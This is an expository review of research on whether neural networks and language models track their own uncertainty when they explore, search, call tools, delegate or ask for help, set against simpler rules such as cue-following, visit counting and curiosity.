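At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Suppose the machines' chances of paying out are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An untried machine has an expected payoff of 1/2, and one that paid nothing on its only pull has an expected payoff of 1/3. An agent that always picked the highest expected payoff would leave the losing machine and try another, without any randomness or interest in information. Its choices would also vary between trials at first, because its early results would vary, and would become more alike as it learned which machine was best. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established their mechanism theoretically.

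In the grid, giving weight to later episodes did raise the score, from 0.41 to 0.67. Reaching a distant goal takes a series of good moves, so an agent is less likely to find it simply by abandoning whatever has just failed.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies a similar principle to language models that act over many steps. Its training method, LaMer, optimizes reward across several episodes, so a model can benefit from exploring in an early one. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, LaMer improved performance by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on Webshop, a simulated online store.

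### Inference or a learned mapping

A network could match the ideal policy by working out probabilities, or it could have learned which action suits each history. It can't have memorized every history. In Mikulik and colleagues' two-machine tasks, where each pull either wins or loses, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories of 20 pulls, and the networks can have been trained on only a tiny fraction of them.

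But the wins and losses on each machine form only 10,626 possible combinations. A network could play optimally by counting wins and losses and learning which machine to choose for each combination, without calculating a probability. The Bayes-optimal player in the experiment worked much like this, since the researchers had computed its Gittins indices in advance.

A network that did this would still track its uncertainty, because its choices would depend on how many results each best guess was based on. But it might not be able to use those counts for a new kind of decision.

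Longer episodes provide some evidence that the networks learned more than a list of responses to familiar histories. Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks on 20-step episodes and then ran them for 30 steps, and the networks still behaved almost ideally. This is not very demanding with slot machines, because by step 20 an agent has usually found the better machine and only has to stay with it. The extra steps are harder in the prediction tasks, because a network has to keep adjusting its estimates by the right amount. For example, if a network starts with a uniform prior and has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, another head should raise its estimated probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.522 after 20 flips, but only to 0.515 after 30.

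Tests are harder to interpret when they change how common each kind of task is. A network trained on slot machines that usually pay out should expect a new machine to pay out too, and will do badly at first if the new machines usually don't. An ideal Bayesian agent with the same starting beliefs would make the same mistake. Researchers should therefore compare the network with that agent, not with one that knows about the change.

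In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents train by navigating to goals in three quarters of an area while wind pushes them off course, and then face goals in the remaining quarter. An agent that considered only the training tasks possible would give goals in that quarter zero probability, which no evidence could raise under Bayes' rule. It could fail to search there even if its inference were perfect. The paper combines meta-learning with a method that learns more general behavior to try to overcome this limitation.

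Other tests look for inconsistencies that a Bayesian agent could not have. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on slot-machine tasks. They trained some of the transformers to predict the best machine from a record of earlier pulls. In theory, with unlimited data and a powerful enough network, this training should produce Thompson sampling.

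One test changed the order of wins and losses in the record given to the network. If a machine's chance of winning is fixed, a win followed by a loss is the same evidence as a loss followed by a win, so the order should not affect the network's choices. Another test used networks that could predict rewards as well as actions, and had them simulate how the game might continue. If a Bayesian agent would now choose a machine with probability 0.7, the average of that probability over all the futures it simulates must also be 0.7. If the average were 0.8, the agent would already have reason to choose the machine more often.

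The networks consistently failed both tests, even when they performed almost as well as Thompson sampling. Forcing them to ignore the order of the record did not solve the problem. These results show that a network can perform well with beliefs that don't fit together as Bayes' rule requires. They don't show that the networks ignore their uncertainty, since a small but systematic difference is enough to fail a test.

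### Looking without using the answer

Kuo and colleagues compared standard meta-learning with a version in which the network's memory is trained to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate part of the network learns from reward how to act on that memory. Both versions came close to ideal performance on ordinary slot machines and on the easier versions of the tiger problem, but the predictive version's memory matched the ideal agent's more closely.

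In the oracle bandit, the predictive network learned the ideal policy. The standard network learned to pull the oracle first but did not consistently use the information it gained. The oracle gives a reward of 0.55, while a random pull on one of the other machines would have given 1.4 on average, so the network gave up an average of 0.85 for information that it often wasted. Training can evidently teach an agent to seek information before it teaches the agent to use that information reliably. An experimenter who recorded only the first pull would have judged the two networks equally good at seeking information.

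In a version of the tiger problem where the tiger sometimes moves, Kuo and colleagues also trained the networks with clues that were right 70% of the time and tested them with clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive network scored −15.9, close to the best possible score, and the standard network scored −25.6.

This suggests that the predictive network had learned to weigh evidence in a way that carried over to better clues. However, an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score about −15.7 in a 30-step game with the researchers' discount factor, so a nearly ideal score may not require judging when to stop listening. The standard network had also done worse on the clues it trained with, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean it failed to adapt to the new ones.

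A better test would vary the right amount of information-seeking from one task to the next. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, built a task in which an agent can pay to consult various tools before guessing a hidden answer. At the start of each episode, the agent can read the starting probabilities, the accuracy and cost of each tool, and the number of consultations allowed. These all change between episodes, so a fixed routine such as "always consult the oracle first" would fail.

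Wu and colleagues also searched for histories in which the decision rules lead to different actions, and compared the trained transformers' choices in those histories with each rule's. Transformers trained only on whether the final answer was right made different decisions from those that also received rewards for intermediate steps. The comparison can show which candidate rule best describes a transformer's choices, but as Wu and colleagues point out, it can't establish that the transformer computes its choices in the same way.

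## When language models search, ask or abstain

A language model that can search the web faces much the same choice as a monkey in front of the tubes. It can answer at once or spend time and money finding out more. It may also be able to ask the user a question, hand the task to another system, or decline to answer, as animals do in opt-out tests. The hidden state is the right answer, and the model's evidence is what it learned in training plus the text in front of it. If the model tracks its uncertainty, it should seek more information mainly when its own answer is likely to be wrong.

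Researchers can decide whether a monkey sees the food go into a tube, but they rarely know exactly what a model learned from its training text. So they ask about events that happened after training ended, or first have the model answer every question without help. Even then, a search looks the same whatever caused it. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) therefore recommends recording which decision the agent faced and how it expected the new evidence to help.

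### Searching for the news

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, October 2026) audited five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believe was after the models' training ended. One question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were about widely known facts, and every model got at least 98.5% of these right without searching. Each question offered "not enough information" as a fifth option, and each model could use its developer's own search tool.

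GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. But 117 of the 200 news questions contained a time word, such as "2025", "recent" or "today", compared with one of the familiar questions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model searched.

| Model | Familiar facts | News, with time words | News, without time words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
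| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

The researchers could not reliably tell when the other two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had searched.

Each model received an awareness score between −1 and 1. On news questions, the score rises if the model searches and answers correctly, and falls if it doesn't search, unless it still gives the right answer for a sound reason. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on news questions with time words and about 0.57 on those without.

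All the news questions came from the same two days, so the models should have lacked the facts equally often whether or not a question contained a time word. If they searched only because they lacked the fact, the wording should not have mattered. The drop therefore suggests that they partly relied on time words to decide when to search.

Both models searched far more often for news than for familiar facts even when the questions contained no time words, so time words can't be the whole explanation. However, the news questions were also about details of particular events, while the familiar ones were more general, so a model could tell them apart without checking what it knew. Some news questions were also easy to guess. Without a search tool, GPT-5 mini answered about half of the news questions and got 72% of those right. If the questions without time words were easier to guess, it may have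 been reasonable for the models to skip some of the searches.

Mistral Small often declined to answer when it could have searched. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 news questions for which it did not search. When it did search, it reached the right answer 38 times out of 39. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that it noticed gaps in its knowledge without acting on them. Counting only searches would miss these abstentions, which are a sign that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart.

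### Using tools on problems the model can already solve

A model's performance without help is a more direct measure of what it can do. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (April 2026), Zeng, You and colleagues had models solve school arithmetic problems eight times each without tools. They divided the problems into those each model solved at least half the time and those it usually failed. They then offered each model tools and let it decide when to use them. These are the averages for six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

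| | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Tool calls per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems the model could usually solve | 93% | 86% | 0.53 |
| Problems it usually failed | 16% | 46% | 0.58 |

Tools raised accuracy on the problems that the models usually failed without them and lowered it somewhat on the others, but the models used tools almost equally often on both. Chance probably exaggerates both changes, because the researchers used the same attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. Tool use also varied by model. GPT-5.2 used tools twice as often on the problems it usually failed as on the others, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used them less often on the problems it usually failed.

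For a finer measure, the researchers had models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools, and added problems from a difficult mathematics competition. They found no consistent relation between how often a model solved a problem alone and how many tool calls it made. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time.

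Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know. The extra tool calls on easy problems are weak evidence for this because the accuracy score did not penalize them, so even an agent that was 95% sure of its answer had a reason to check. The missing calls on hard problems are stronger evidence, although a model might also skip a tool because it doesn't expect the tool to help.

Models may also call tools that they would say they don't need. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' stated need for tools with their actual use. The test included 398 tasks, such as translating or summarizing a text, that should need no tools. GPT-5.5 said it needed none on 68% of these tasks but used none on only 33%. For GPT-5, the figures were 94% and 59%. The older GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, at 24% and 46%. The researchers judged whether tasks needed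 tools by their type, without measuring what each model could do.

Using the same questions in several tests can reveal such inconsistencies. *MIRROR* (2026) compares how a model bets points, skips questions, chooses between easy and hard ones, calls tools and hedges its language, to see whether the model treats the same questions as hard across all five behaviors.

### Handing a question to a teammate

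*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the animal opt-out test to language models with a task called the Delegate Game. A model first takes a test alone to establish which questions it can answer. Before the game, it also sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then meets the questions from its first test again and can either answer each one or hand it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right as possible between them. If the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it should hand over the questions it got wrong on the first test more often than those it got right.

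A model could also do this by judging how hard a question looks. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, its subject, and either the type of answer or how hard people had rated the question. He also controlled for some models' estimates of what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. The resulting partial correlation measures how closely a model's decisions follow its earlier performance after accounting for these factors. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

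Ackerman tested 17 models from February 2024 to August 2025 on four sets of science and general-knowledge questions. Many had a significant partial correlation between getting a question wrong on the first test and handing it over, but the highest was only 0.3. More recent models generally did better.

Correctness is a crude measure of a model's uncertainty, because a model can guess correctly or be confident and wrong. For some models, Ackerman also had the probabilities they gave to the four options on the first test. He summarized these by their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is at its maximum of 2 bits if a model gives each option 25%, and is about 0.24 bits if it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. The partial correlation between entropy and handing over a question was nearly 0.5 in the model where it was highest, which leaves unexplained about three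 quarters of the variation in that model's decisions that remains after controlling for other factors.

Some of the rest came from misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted handing over a question were found in questions the models were better at. For example, several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to hand over questions, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever got more questions right with its teammate than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

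Models' decisions to ask for clarification have a similarly weak connection to their uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes models that follow instructions to place pieces, where it is sometimes unclear which piece the speaker means. Three models asked more questions when the probabilities they gave to the possible pieces were more spread out. However, this spread predicted their mistakes too poorly for them to use it reliably to decide when to ask.

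Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that researchers disagree about how well models judge their own answers and have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models. Ackerman's results suggest that a model's decisions depend partly on its own uncertainty, since the model's entropy predicts them even after he controls for how hard the question looks. But he could control only for the cues he thought to measure.

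### Difficulty learned from text

Language models can learn from their training text which questions are hard. Exam reports, teaching guides and online discussions describe which questions people get wrong, and more recent text describes what language models get wrong. A model may therefore have learned that questions about minor officials are hard, in the same way that it learned that Paris is the capital of France.

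Suppose two models are identical except that one was trained on the records of a small town. Someone asks both who was mayor there in 1893. If they judge difficulty only by the kind of question, both will search, although one already knows the answer. Their searches may be sensible on average, but they depend on what models usually know, not on what each model knows. The dolphin in the earliest opt-out experiment may have done something similar by learning which tones rarely led to a reward.

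Several studies suggest that general knowledge of which questions are hard explains much of what models predict about their own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict, from a question alone, whether each model would answer it correctly. The two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and the same was true of Llama's. If each had private information about what it knew, it should have predicted its own success better than the other model did.

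*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, May 2026) compared confidence judgments from 20 leading models. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they could not answer it. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before judging their confidence.

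*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions about behavior. Models did as well predicting what capable AI agents in general would do as predicting what they themselves would do. The average of other models' predictions about themselves also predicted a model's behavior better than the model's own answers did, scoring 0.35 compared with 0.24. But that comparison favors the other models, because averaging removes some of their errors.

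All three studies are about predictions, but a model might act on private information that it doesn't use when it describes itself. The entropy result in the Delegate Game is some evidence of this. The evidence would be stronger if a model's own entropy predicted its decisions better than another model's entropy did, since models tend to find the same questions hard.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that a model should not be able to pass any test of self-knowledge using only cues in the input. They reexamined experiments in which models had to guess labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that received only the input did at least as well as the models, so the models' success did not show that they could detect that activity.

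### Weighing the cost of asking

An agent that estimates the value of information should respond to both its own uncertainty and the penalty for checking. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. In one task, a prize is in one of three boxes. The model can choose a box immediately or check one first, which reduces the prize by a known amount.

Suppose the three boxes have a 70%, 20% and 10% chance of holding a prize worth 1. Choosing the first box immediately is worth 0.70 on average. If each check reduces the prize to 90% of its current value, the best plan is to check the first box and then, if it is empty, the second, which is worth 0.873 on average. If each check halves the prize, checking any box before choosing is worth at most 0.45, so the model should choose the first box immediately.

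When the researchers told Qwen3-8B the probabilities and let it reason in writing, its actions matched their reference rule in 94% of games. Without the probabilities, they matched in 23%. Much of this difference is unsurprising, because a model can't follow a rule that uses probabilities it doesn't have. The model's 20% match rate when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason in writing is more informative. It could weigh what it would lose by checking, but it needed both the probabilities and written reasoning to do so.

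Ding and colleagues describe their rule as optimal, but an agent that follows it sometimes checks too much. The agent chooses a box only when that box's probability of holding the prize is greater than the fraction of the prize left after a check. If the three boxes are equally likely and a check leaves 40% of the prize, the agent checks first and earns 27% of the prize on average, whereas choosing at once would earn 33%.

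In a more realistic task, the model could look up documents before answering factual questions, but doing so reduced the reward for a correct answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value. By itself, Qwen3-8B responded only weakly to this reduction. It tended to answer directly if it could generate a plausible answer and to look one up otherwise.

The researchers then asked the model how confident it was, used its results on other questions to correct its heavy overconfidence, and put the corrected estimate into its instructions. With this estimate, the model looked up documents more often when the penalty for doing so was small and less often when it was large. Its average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. The corrected estimates may have helped partly by giving the model its overall error rate, rather than by identifying which answers to doubt.

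In a November 2026 study, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues let models answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point either way, but consulting the expert carried a penalty for waiting. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 points, even if the expert was correct. A wrong answer of its own would have earned 0, so asking always led to a lower score, however uncertain the model was.

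All seven open models in the main experiment still asked, on 21% to 94% of questions. A broader test of 46 models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, both from 2026. At the highest cost, 16 of the 46 clearly asked on more than half the questions, and another 12 clearly asked on more than 5%.

All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, as measured separately by You et al. When waiting was free, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. But they barely responded to the quality of the help. When the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the share of questions on which they asked changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points, although it should have risen by 42 to 72.

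The models' requests therefore varied with their uncertainty but did not reflect the value of the answer. Part of the problem was that the models had trouble combining the numbers. When they had to work out from stated accuracies and costs which action would score higher, they chose correctly on only 59% to 69% of trials. When they were given both expected scores, they chose correctly on at least 83%.

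The wording of the instructions also mattered. Five of the seven models asked more often when the instructions added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. Given behavior like this, one can't infer a model's uncertainty from the most points it will give up for help. A model that gives up 1.5 points for help worth at most 1 may not be taking the lost points into account.

In another task, eight models could pass general-knowledge questions to Qwen3-32B. The researchers used a simple rule, based on each model's stated confidence, to choose between its answer and Qwen3-32B's. This rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions. It did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its stated confidence on each question, so the stated confidence didn't help decide which questions to pass on.

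### Habits from training and instructions

Training can teach a model when to search without teaching it to estimate what it doesn't know. Developers often train models to use tools by rewarding correct final answers. If tool calls aren't penalized, a model can learn to make one whenever it might help. Zeng and colleagues found that tool calls increased by 65% during this kind of training. When they also rewarded models for using fewer tools, calls fell by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 61% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy.

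Including the cost in the reward does not always teach a model when to seek information. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a programming task in which it had to read data files of unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or try running its code immediately, and the file names gave hints about the format. The researchers varied the costs, so sometimes it was better to try the code first. Both before and after training, the model always ran at least one test first, a habit that someone who saw only the tests could easily mistake for caution about an unfamiliar file. The model began to adapt when a separate small network supplied the probability of each format.

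Instructions can have the same effect. In the October audit, models were instructed to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know. A model could follow the first part by checking for words like "today". Because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, yet it searched in much the same pattern as Grok 4 Fast, which did. So the instruction was not necessary for that pattern, but GPT-5 mini could have learned a similar rule in training.

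A single sentence can change whether a model seeks help. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, interrupted models just before they finished reasoning and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The models then continued reasoning and either answered or called a tool. Across tests of nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM families, the models called tools more often after the second sentence, by a median of 21 percentage points. In two larger models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

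A model with a good estimate of its own ability should accept the sentence expressing doubt only on problems it can't solve. In the nine open models, only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do alone, which was 2 points better than changing decisions at random. The researchers judged each model's ability from one attempt at each problem, which makes good choices harder to detect. Still, written doubt can evidently make a model seek help whether or not it needs it. If training teaches a model to write doubtfully about certain topics, the model could search on those topics without estimating what it knows about them.

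### Exploring from evidence in the prompt

Bandit tasks avoid part of this problem, because a model can't have learned from text which of two new slot machines pays better. All its evidence comes from its choices during the game, so researchers can calculate how uncertain it should be about each machine.

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave models from 2024 and 2025 two tasks that people had already done. In one, 45 people had played games of ten choices between two machines with fixed average payoffs. In the other, 31 people had made 300 choices among four machines whose average payoffs kept changing. Each prompt listed the earlier choices and payoffs, so the models did not have to remember them. The researchers estimated how large a bonus each person and model gave to machines whose average payoff was uncertain, how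 random their choices were, and how strongly they tended to repeat their last choice.

With two machines, models that answered without reasoning chose more randomly than people and did less directed exploration. Written reasoning generally made their choices less random and increased the bonus they gave to uncertainty. When it reasoned at length, OpenAI's o3-mini gave uncertainty a larger bonus than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash approached the human level.

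Reasoning helped much less with four changing machines. The estimated bonuses of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose but stayed negative, so these models still tended to avoid the machines they knew least about. The researchers estimated the habit of repeating the last choice separately, so it does not explain this avoidance. Models designed for reasoning also showed much less directed exploration than people.

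The success with two machines may be partly due to training text, which includes many descriptions of bandit problems and of rules for solving them, such as adding a bonus for uncertainty. A model that recognized the task and followed such a rule would still be tracking its uncertainty, but it might not do so in a less familiar task.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that separates seeking information from seeking reward. A player has four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the unusual button. Only this answer earns points, so the only reason to press a button is to learn from it. On some rounds, certain buttons are unavailable.

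The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is most likely to be the unusual one, which leads to the right answer 68% of the time. People succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. To separate two kinds of mistake, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had gathered. The gap between the best strategy's success rate and the ideal reasoner's measures poor choices of what to press, and the gap between the ideal reasoner's rate and the player's own measures poor use of the results.

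Several models used the evidence at least as well as people when they reasoned at length, but every model was worse than people at gathering it. Longer reasoning reduced losses from poor use of evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor gathering by only 3.0. The network in the oracle bandit showed the opposite pattern, learning to pull the oracle before it could reliably use the answer.

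GPT-5's choices depended heavily on whether it used extended reasoning. Without it, the model pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Even late in the longest games, the button it pressed had about a 25% chance of being the unusual one, no better than a random choice. With extended reasoning, that figure rose to 61%. People still followed the best strategy more closely than the reasoning models did, especially when the most likely button was unavailable and they had to choose another one to test.

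## Simple rules that produce the same actions, and tests that tell them apart

An agent can listen for the tiger, ask for help or try an unfamiliar slot machine without estimating how likely it is to be wrong. Nine rules could produce such behavior, and only one, seeking information for its own sake, requires the agent to keep probabilities.

| Rule | What the agent stores | When it looks or explores | Change that exposes it |
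| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always check first | Whether it has checked yet | Before every choice | Show it the answer beforehand |
| Check on a cue | A list of cues | When it meets a cue | Separate the cue from the uncertainty |
| Check when time has passed | Time since the last check | After a fixed interval | Make the world change faster or slower |
| Wait for a fixed lead | A running count of clues | Until one side is far enough ahead | Change the accuracy of the clues |
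| Choose the least-visited option | Visits to each option | When another option has fewer visits | Make some options noisier than others |
| Start with optimistic values | One estimated payoff per option | Until poor results lower its estimates | Raise every payoff above the starting values |
| Seek surprise | Predictions of what it will observe | Where its predictions fail | Add a source of pure noise |
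| Seek information for its own sake | Probabilities for whatever it can learn about | Where it can learn most | Offer answers that cannot affect any choice |
| Look up the history in a table | An action for every history | When the table lists a look | Present a new combination |

Amin and colleagues classify exploration methods based on visit counts, optimism and prediction errors as directed exploration, because the agent uses something it has learned to decide where to explore. Engineers therefore apply the label to agents that store very different kinds of information.

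### Habits, cues and clocks

An agent that always checks before choosing will check even when it has just seen the answer. A failed check can also reveal this rule. Suppose an animal bends down to look into a tube, but a shutter blocks its view. If it is following the rule, it can now choose, because it has checked. But an animal that looked because it didn't know the food's location still doesn't know it, and should look again once the shutter lifts.

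To detect an agent that seeks information only in response to a cue, an experimenter has to vary the cue independently of whether the agent knows the answer. For example, a language model that decides whether to search by looking for the word "today" in a question will search for facts it already knows when the word is present and fail to search for facts it doesn't know when the word is absent.

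Checking at fixed intervals can work well and look the same as tracking uncertainty. Suppose a guard watches a gate that has a 5% chance each minute of switching between open and shut. After *k* minutes without a look, the chance that the gate is as the guard last saw it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ. A guard who wants to be at least 80% sure should look about every five minutes, which is also what a guard following a five-minute timer would do. If the chance of switching falls to 1% a minute, a guard who tracks uncertainty can wait 25 minutes, but the timer will still ring after five. Fog also separates the two. If the guard looks but can't see the gate, the timer resets, while a guard who tracks uncertainty is still unsure and needs to look again.

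### Surprise, information and reward

Three hypothetical screens stand beside the tiger's doors. The first shows where the tiger is, the second shows how a coin landed yesterday, and the third shows a new coin flip every time the agent looks. Each screen has two equally likely outcomes, so a first look at any screen is equally surprising.

An agent that only wants to open the right door has reason to look once at the first screen. An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake will look once at each of the first two screens and then stop, because watching the third doesn't help it predict the next flip. An agent that seeks surprise will eventually settle on the third screen and keep watching it, and one that prefers the least-visited option will cycle through all three.

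*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the standard terms for the difference between the screens. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data can't remove. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors confuses the two. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. It became known as the noisy-TV problem after researchers gave a curious agent the remote control to an unpredictable television.

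Seeking surprise can look like good judgment when there is no such noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes agents that played video games with prediction error as their only reward. One version scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The agents also avoided dying. An observer might have mistaken this for caution, but they did it because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could easily predict.

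*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures how much noise harms an agent's learning, using a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The agent can learn to predict what it will see in one half of the grid, but in the other half 200 pixels turn on or off at random on every visit. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors finished with an error of 7.11 on the learnable half, which is about as high as the lowest possible error on the noise (about 7.07). An agent rewarded for reducing its errors finished at 2.94 on the learnable half. The second agent can avoid the noise without using any probabilities, just by comparing its recent errors with its older ones.

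Success rates may not reveal which rule an agent follows. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), adding a noisy television lowered the success rate of a novelty-seeking agent by about 11% and that of a goal-seeking agent by about 8%. But the novelty-seeker spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television.

People also keep returning to noise. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, had people move through a network of 61 images in search of one of three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. From one image, participants could enter a region of 50 images where most moves led to another of the 50 at random. Given the layout, participants could be expected to find the same goal in each of five rounds. For some, this goal was worth only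 2 francs, so they had reason to look for a better one.

An agent that seeks information would gradually lose interest in the random region. But participants with the 2-franc goal searched it for as long in the last round as in the second, and some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also explored it. Poor memory does not explain this, since 30 of the 57 people in the analysis could afterwards reconstruct the whole path to the goal. A novelty-seeking model reproduced their behavior well.

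*Novelty is not surprise* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. A preference for rarely visited states fitted people's exploration better than optimistic initial expectations or a search for surprise or uncertainty did. Participants knew that a reward existed but not how to reach it, so it made sense to try places they had seldom visited. The researchers suggest that people who had to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead.

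An agent that seeks information for its own sake represents its uncertainty, but differs from a reward-seeking agent in why it seeks information. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) shows how such a drive can arise without anyone adding it by hand. It compares an agent that pursues the outcomes it desires most with one that tries to match the range of outcomes it expects to the range it desires. The second agent's objective includes a reward for information.

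They conclude that maximizing reward does not by itself produce directed information-seeking. However, their agents choose a whole sequence of actions in advance, so the agents can't plan to respond to what they observe. An agent that can plan to respond to its observations listens for the tiger because listening earns it more reward. The test with yesterday's coin distinguishes this agent from one that values information for its own sake.

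### Counting visits and starting with high hopes

If a machine's payoffs have standard deviation σ, the average of *n* draws has a standard error of σ/√n, which measures how far that average is likely to be from the machine's true average. When all machines are equally noisy, the one with the fewest draws has the largest standard error, so an agent that counts visits will explore the same machines as one that tracks uncertainty.

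The two rules give different results when the noise differs. The last row shows how much one more draw would typically change the estimate of an agent that began with no expectations.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draws so far | 4 | 1 |
| Noise in each draw | 8 | 2 |
| Standard error | 4 | 2 |
| Typical change after another draw | 1.8 | 1.4 |

An agent that counts visits explores machine B, while an agent that uses its uncertainty explores machine A. The Horizon Task can't tell these agents apart because all its machines are equally noisy. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras's experiment, which has safe and risky machines, comes closer to telling them apart, but people may have favored the risky machines partly because of their label.

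An agent does not always learn the most by drawing from the machine it is most uncertain about. Suppose machine A had a noise of 20 and the agent had drawn from it 25 times. Its standard error would still be 4, but another draw would typically change the estimate by only 0.8. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible should now choose machine B, but so should one that counts visits, so this version of the test would not tell them apart.

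An agent with optimistic starting values doesn't need a count. Suppose it first expects 100 points from every machine and moves its estimate for a machine halfway toward each payoff it receives. After a machine gives 40 points, its estimate falls to 70, and the agent tries another machine whose estimate is still 100. It works through all the machines, much as an agent that wanted to learn about them would.

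The agent's single estimate for each machine combines how well the machine pays with how often the agent has tried it. An estimate of 70 could come from one payoff of 40 or from dozens of payoffs of 70, and the agent treats the two machines identically. The agent also stops exploring if the experimenter announces that every payoff has risen by 100 points. The first machine it tries might then pay 140, which raises that machine's estimate to 120, and the agent never tries another.

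People show something like this optimism. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best fitted people's choices gave higher starting values to new pictures than to pictures they had seen before the task. Seeing a picture beforehand told people nothing about its payoff, so this bonus seems to reflect novelty more than uncertainty about the payoff.

### The counter that solves the tiger problem

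In the single tiger game, a simple counter is enough to follow the best rule, which is to open a door at a lead of three. The next table shows what happens if the accuracy of the sounds changes but the counter stays the same.

| Accuracy of each sound | Chance the door is safe at a lead of three | Best lead | Average reward with the counter | Average reward with the best lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
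| 95% | 99.99% | 2 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 85% | 99.5% | 3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 65% | 86.5% | 4 | −12.2 | −9.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −54 | −45 |

The lead at which the agent opens is more informative than the reward it earns. At 95% accuracy, the counter loses less than a point per game, which an experimenter could easily miss. But it always listens until it has a lead of three, even though a lead of two would be enough.

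Mixing sounds of different accuracy within a game reveals sooner whether an agent is using the counter. Suppose an agent hears three faint sounds from the left, each 65% accurate, and two clear sounds from the right, each 85% accurate. The counter favors the left by one sound, but by Bayes' rule the odds are about five to one that the tiger is on the right. An agent could handle this case with a weighted score that adds 1.73 to a side for each clear sound and 0.62 for each faint one.

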